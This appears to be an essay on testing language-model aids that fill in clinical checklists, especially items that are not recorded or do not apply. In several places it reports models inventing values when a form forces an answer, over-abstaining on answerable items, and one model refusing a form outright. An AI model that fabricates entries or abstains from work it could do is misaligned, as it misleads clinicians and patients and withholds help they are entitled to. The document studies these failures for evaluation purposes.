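The scores in the two-step rule could serve as a reward of this kind. With *L* = 3, a model filling in the verbal item for an intubated patient would score −3 for a grade of 1, 0 for "I don't know" and 1 for "not applicable". The model would do better by giving the reason it can't grade the item, but only when it was fairly sure of that reason. Training would require records with correct "not applicable" labels, which most existing charts lack.

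### From trivia and mathematics to forms

Shi and colleagues provide the best evidence that abstention carries over to new subjects. They trained their models only on mathematics, but two of them went from refusing fewer than 10% of unanswerable factual questions to refusing more than 90%. They conclude that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge.

The test cannot support that conclusion on its own, because it contained no factual questions that the models should have answered. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything outside mathematics would have scored 100%. The unanswerable questions came from SelfAware, where a question's wording alone often shows that it has no answer. Shi and colleagues say that clinical use needs further testing.

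Moon's results are less encouraging, even though they involve a much smaller change of subject. One method left the model unchanged and used software to decide which answers to release. The software prompted the model to judge whether its answer was true, then used labelled examples to convert the response into a probability. With examples from one trivia collection, TriviaQA, and a threshold of 75%, the method did worse on another, PopQA, than if it had released no answers. With examples from PopQA, it was cautious on TriviaQA and did fairly well. An aid that uses such a threshold therefore needs labelled examples from the form it will fill in.

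Trained abstention can also depend on the wording of the request. After Moon trained OLMo 3 to apply thresholds, the model answered 1% of questions at a threshold of 75%, but at least 93% when Moon added an instruction to keep replies to a few words. The version trained on four thresholds had the same weakness. A hospital form that asks for short entries could have a similar effect.

Form items also require a different skill from mathematics problems with a deleted number, where the gap is in the problem itself. To complete the verbal item on a coma chart correctly, the model has to connect it with a breathing tube mentioned elsewhere in the notes. Practice at spotting deleted numbers might make a model more willing to write "unknown", which is better than a false 1 but still gives the wrong reason for the missing score.

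Training on the form's own items is therefore more promising. The examples could include the same patient with a tube, without one, and with no record of whether she had one, so that the model must rely on the notes instead of the item's wording. They should also include enough ordinary patients that abstaining too often lowers the reward.

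## How to test an aid on items that do not apply

Matched patients like these can also test a finished aid, as long as it did not train on them. Suppose a hospital has bought a language model that reads a patient's notes and fills in a stroke checklist. Before anyone relies on the checklist, the hospital needs to know whether "slurred speech: no" means that someone heard the patient speak clearly.

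### Forms that force an answer

Testing should start with the form, because a model can't answer "not applicable" if the form doesn't offer that option. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had language models play school students with different degrees of ADHD, then used ADHD questionnaires to check whether each character stayed consistent. The model playing the student scored 26 items from 0 ("never") to 3 ("frequently") and was told "Do NOT skip any question." Three other models had to give the student a number on each of 30 items after reading only three turns of conversation.

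If an item is about waiting in a queue and the three turns are about homework, the rater can only report that the subject never came up by scoring 0, which also means "never". This may have affected the results. For the characters with the strongest ADHD, the raters' average score fell from 16.0 to 12.0 out of 36 over nine turns of free conversation, but stayed at about 18 when fixed questions kept returning to lessons, group work and homework. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues describe the fall as a drift in the character's behaviour, but acknowledge that the ratings depend on what each segment shows. A "no evidence" option would help to distinguish a change in behaviour from a change of subject.

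*PAUSE* (Alam, 2026) takes the opposite approach. It is a web questionnaire about how much of their thinking people hand over to AI, and every question has a "not applicable" option. The tool drops those answers, averages the rest within each of four areas and scales the result to 0–100. It shows no score for an area if someone has answered fewer than three of its questions.

The minimum is useful because a score based on few answers is unstable. Each answer is worth 0 to 4 points. Moving one answer by a single step changes the score by 3.6 points when there are seven answers and by 8.3 when there are three. With three answers, moving one from lowest to highest changes the score by 33 points, more than the width of one of the tool's four result bands. Dropping answers also has the weakness seen on the skin questionnaire. Someone who has stopped writing her own messages because AI writes them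 all may tick "not applicable" for a question about drafting, and dropping that answer removes the clearest sign of what the tool is meant to detect.

### What happens when the form offers a way out

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested the effect of the form by giving thirteen models the same material and question and changing only the answer format. In one set of cases, a social media post had 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but the text of the replies was missing. The models had to describe how people had reacted, first in prose, then in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence" or a blank in every field, and then in a form that required a value in every field. The table shows how often they invented a reaction.

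| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form that requires values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine smaller open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

In prose, GPT-5.5 nearly always said that it had no replies to judge, so the required fields caused its inventions. In a smaller experiment, telling it not to infer people's feelings made no difference while the fields were required. Haiku invented nothing on the last form because it refused to fill it in and wrote an explanation instead. The explanation was honest, but software expecting a completed form would treat it as a crash.

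The type of field also matters. Usman gave GPT-5.5 support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. In all 20 trials, the model invented the customer's mood, which it had to pick from a fixed list. It never invented a quotation, because that field accepted free text and the model could write that none was available. Fields with a fixed list of answers therefore need extra options most.

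Adding the options was not enough for the smaller models. In a further test, software blocked any output that did not fit the form, which allowed the answer "insufficient evidence". Five open models completed 203 forms in total and never gave that answer for people's overall mood. A hospital that runs a small model on its own computers should therefore check that the model uses the options.

In these experiments, the values missing from the material do exist, since the customer did say something on the phone. The experiments don't show whether a model can distinguish such a value from one that does not exist, and "insufficient evidence" would cover both. The hospital's form needs "not recorded" and "not applicable" as separate answers, each with a definition that does not mention the model's confidence. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) contrasts an instruction to abstain when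 unsure with one to abstain when none of the choices is correct, and only the second fits a patient with a breathing tube.

Offering separate options can also introduce errors. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, had a small version of GPT-5.4 fill in 17 items from 6,500 hospital discharge summaries, using three differently worded prompts and the answers "yes", "no" and "not documented". Of the disagreements between prompts, 68.6% were between "no" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no". Merging "no" with "not documented" would make the results look far more consistent, but it would discard the distinction the hospital wants to test. Murin had no human labels, so the study shows that the models used the options inconsistently but not which answers were right.

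People also use such options more readily than some models do. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians and GPT-4o interviewed simulated psychiatric patients, and a form about each interview included the option "unclear/not addressed". The clinicians chose it for 50% of the scored items and GPT-4o for 22%. When a topic had not come up in an interview, the clinicians still gave a definite answer 27.8% of the time and GPT-4o 56.8%. The sample is tiny and GPT-4o is old, but someone testing a form can use the same measure by counting definite answers on topics missing from the notes.

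Adding an option such as "not applicable" can also make an aid less accurate on items that do apply. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports that one image-reading model's accuracy fell from 61.4% to 55.7% when "none of the above" was added to questions that already had a right option. The hospital should therefore run the same notes through a yes/no form and through the form with four answers. Any fall in correct "present" and "absent" entries on the second form is due to the extra options.

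### Four versions of one note

The test notes should differ as little as possible, so that a change in the aid's answer has only one possible cause. Here the item is "slurred speech at the 14:00 assessment", and only the sentence in italics changes. The test leaves out "recorded as unknown" for simplicity.

| Correct answer | Note |
|---|---|
| Present | Mrs Hall, 71, has a weak left arm. At 14:00 she was awake and squeezed a hand on request. *Her speech was slurred when she gave her name.* Blood pressure 165/90. |
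| Absent | Mrs Hall, 71, has a weak left arm. At 14:00 she was awake and squeezed a hand on request. *Her speech was clear when she gave her name.* Blood pressure 165/90. |
| Not recorded | Mrs Hall, 71, has a weak left arm. At 14:00 she was awake and squeezed a hand on request. *A nurse checked her name against her wristband.* Blood pressure 165/90. |
| Not applicable | Mrs Hall, 71, has a weak left arm. At 14:00 she was awake and squeezed a hand on request. *She had a breathing tube between her vocal cords.* Blood pressure 165/90. |

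The third note has a sentence about the wristband so that the aid cannot use a shorter note as a clue. The fourth doesn't say that she could not speak, because real notes often leave the reader to infer that.

An aid could still pass by reacting to the words "breathing tube". Two more notes guard against this, much as the mild edits in RefusalBench do. One changes the sentence to "Her breathing tube came out at noon, and her speech was clear at 14:00", which makes the answer "absent". The other ends that sentence after "noon", which makes the answer "not recorded". A harder set would mention the tube only on page two of a long record.

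A language model can draft hundreds of test notes, but clinicians should label a sample without seeing the intended answers. Muhamed and colleagues found that models approved 91.0% of their own edits to one set of questions, compared with 82.1% of other models' edits.

Matched notes matter because an aid can score well on unanswerable items just by abstaining often. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research. Each question came in two versions, one with the right answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place. Both versions included "I abstain from answering" as an option.

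ChatGPT Astra abstained on about 74% of the questions with no right option, but also on 63% of those that had one, so the first figure alone overstates how well it detected the missing option. Across the eight models, removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant for just two. The Arctic questions all had answers in the published research, so the study tested whether models notice a missing option rather than an inapplicable question, though the paired design works for both.

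For the checklist, a strict measure is the share of patients for whom the aid gets all four versions right. An aid that always treats silence as "absent" scores zero. The hospital should run each note through the aid several times, since answers can vary between runs. It should calculate the margin of error from the number of patients, not notes, because the four versions of Mrs Hall's note are not independent cases.

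### Scoring 1,000 items

Matched notes contain equal numbers of each state, but ordinary records do not, so the hospital also needs a test on ordinary records. Suppose clinicians label 1,000 checklist items from real notes and find 300 present, 550 absent, 100 not recorded and 50 not applicable. Aid A labels all the present and absent items correctly and calls the rest "absent". The next table, a confusion matrix, has a row for each correct state, a column for each answer and a final column for the recall for each state.

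| Correct state | "Present" | "Absent" | "Not recorded" | "Not applicable" | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present (300) | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Absent (550) | 0 | 550 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Not recorded (100) | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Not applicable (50) | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Aid A is right on 850 items, or 85%, but it marks all 150 items in the last two groups "absent", so 150 of its 700 "absent" entries are false. Aid B uses all four answers and makes some mistakes in every row.

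| Correct state | "Present" | "Absent" | "Not recorded" | "Not applicable" | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present (300) | 276 | 9 | 12 | 3 | 92% |
| Absent (550) | 10 | 440 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Not recorded (100) | 4 | 10 | 80 | 6 | 80% |
| Not applicable (50) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 40 | 80% |

The average of the four recalls is 83% for aid B and 50% for aid A, and only 23 of B's 463 "absent" entries are false. A buyer who compares only accuracy would still choose A, because B is right on fewer items (836, or 83.6%).

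Aid B's drawback is that it abstains on some items it should answer. The notes contain an answer for 850 items, and B marks 115 of those "not recorded" or "not applicable", an over-abstention rate of 13.5%. Aid A's rate is zero. The hospital should report the over-abstention rate next to the recalls.

Precision depends heavily on the share of items that do not apply. Only 40 of B's 69 "not applicable" entries are right (58%). With the same error rates on the matched notes, where a quarter of the items do not apply, 88% would be right. Matched notes are good for measuring recall, but measuring how far staff can trust an entry requires ordinary records.

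Published results show the same problem. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had a model grade 100 chatbot replies, including on how specific their advice was. The question about specificity did not apply to nine of the replies. The model marked 16 replies "N/A", and six of those were correct. It agreed with the reference labels on whether the question applied for 87% of replies, but a model that never wrote "N/A" would have agreed for 91%.

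Small groups also leave a wide margin of error. Aid B got 40 of 50 inapplicable items right, so its true recall on such items could plausibly be between about 67% and 89%, even if the 50 items are independent.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

These tables count a missed stroke symptom and an unnecessary trip to the bedside as one error each. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of how well models extract data from documents, separates invented values from omitted ones because they carry different risks. A stroke checklist needs finer weights, and the clinicians should agree on them before anyone sees the results. The weights below are made up.

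| Error | Consequence | Weight | Aid A | Aid B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present, marked "absent" or "not applicable" | A symptom goes unnoticed | 20 | 0 | 12 |
| Not recorded, marked "absent" or "not applicable" | Nobody makes a check that is due | 5 | 100 | 16 |
| Not applicable, marked "absent" | Staff rule out a symptom that nobody could test | 5 | 50 | 4 |
| Any other state, marked "present" | False alarm | 3 | 0 | 15 |
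| Any other state, marked "not recorded" | A needless check | 1 | 0 | 97 |
| Absent, marked "not applicable" | A useful negative finding is lost | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **750** | **502** |

Aid B now does better, but this depends on the first weight, because A never misses a recorded symptom and B misses 12. If the clinicians set that weight above about 41, A has the lower total. The hospital should check whether the ranking stays the same under all the weights its clinicians consider reasonable. The weights also affect how sure the aid should be before it makes each entry, as with the abstention threshold.

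### Skip rules or model judgement

If an aid fails on inapplicable items, the hospital can use a skip rule instead of the model to decide which items apply. For example, the rule might mark every speech item "not applicable" if the patient has a breathing tube. The question about the tube is then the *gate*, since its answer determines whether the speech items can apply.

The best argument for rules is that they give the same result every time. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared a rule-based program with a small language model on lung cancer cases. Both received the same facts about each patient and had to choose which of nine treatment scenarios applied. The program matched the scenario in the clinicians' plans for 79.9% of patients. The model matched it for 59.5% with the best prompt, which contained the guideline's rules word for word. Telling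 the model to reason step by step did not help, and adding worked examples to that prompt cut the figure to 35.4%.

Larger models also make mistakes with branching forms. *Evaluating the Challenges of LLMs in Real-world Medical Follow-up* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 32 patient follow-up forms and found that more than half had questions that depended on earlier answers. When three models ran a 53-question form with simulated patients, Qwen-plus jumped to the wrong question 10 times, DeepSeek-chat eight times and GPT-4.1 five times. Defenders of model judgement can reply that these models are from 2025 or earlier and that such errors are not inevitable. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) describes an AI interviewer that ran a 123-question survey with branching, and adds that these interviewers can branch on the meaning of an answer in the person's own words, which a fixed rule can't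 do unless the answer is coded first.

A rule also fails on cases that its writer did not foresee. A patient who has had her voice box removed may have no breathing tube, so the rule would treat her speech as testable. Some patients with a tube through the neck can talk using a valve, and the rule would hide any slurring in their speech. Supporters of rules can answer that a single correction fixes an exception for every later patient, whereas a model may handle the same case differently next week. But someone has to notice the exception first, and a neatly completed form gives them little reason to look for one.

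Letting a model choose its questions helps most when people disclose little. *Optimal Question Selection from a Large Question Bank for Clinical Field Recovery* (2026) used simulated psychiatric patients to compare a fixed sequence of questions with questions that a model chose as it went along. The two methods did about equally well with most patients. With guarded patients who gave short answers, the fixed sequence did much worse, while the model still recovered 89% of the target information. This result supports letting a model decide how to ask, but it is weaker evidence about who should decide whether an item applies.

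The most serious weakness of rules is that they depend on correct answers to the gate questions. When Lu and colleagues kept the same rules but replaced the structured facts with a free-text summary and the model's own guess at the cancer's stage, their program's agreement with the clinicians' plans fell from 67.0% to 24.7%. On the psychiatric intake form, a "no" to one gate question hides four further questions, so a single wrong "no" removes all four.

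If a gate controls five items and is wrong for 2% of 1,000 patients, the rule makes 100 false entries, five for each of 20 patients. A model that classifies each item separately and is wrong 3% of the time makes 150 false entries. The rule makes fewer errors, but they are harder to notice because all five entries for a patient agree with the wrong gate value. The model's errors are more likely to contradict other entries, such as "breathing tube: yes" with "slurred speech: no", which software can detect. The best protection for a rule is to allow "not recorded" as a value for the gate, which leaves the speech items open until someone has checked for a tube.

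A sensible way to divide the work is to have the model find the gate fact and copy out the sentence that supports it, and have the rule fill in the items that depend on that fact. The model can flag a possible exception, such as a patient who talks through a valve, but a person decides whether to override the rule.

The hospital can test this division by running the matched notes three times: with the model judging every item, with the rule applied to clinicians' gate answers, and with the rule applied to the model's gate answers. The second run shows how good the rule is, and comparing it with the third shows how much the model's gate errors worsen the results. If the second run goes well and the third goes badly, adding more rules won't help, because the model is misreading the notes.
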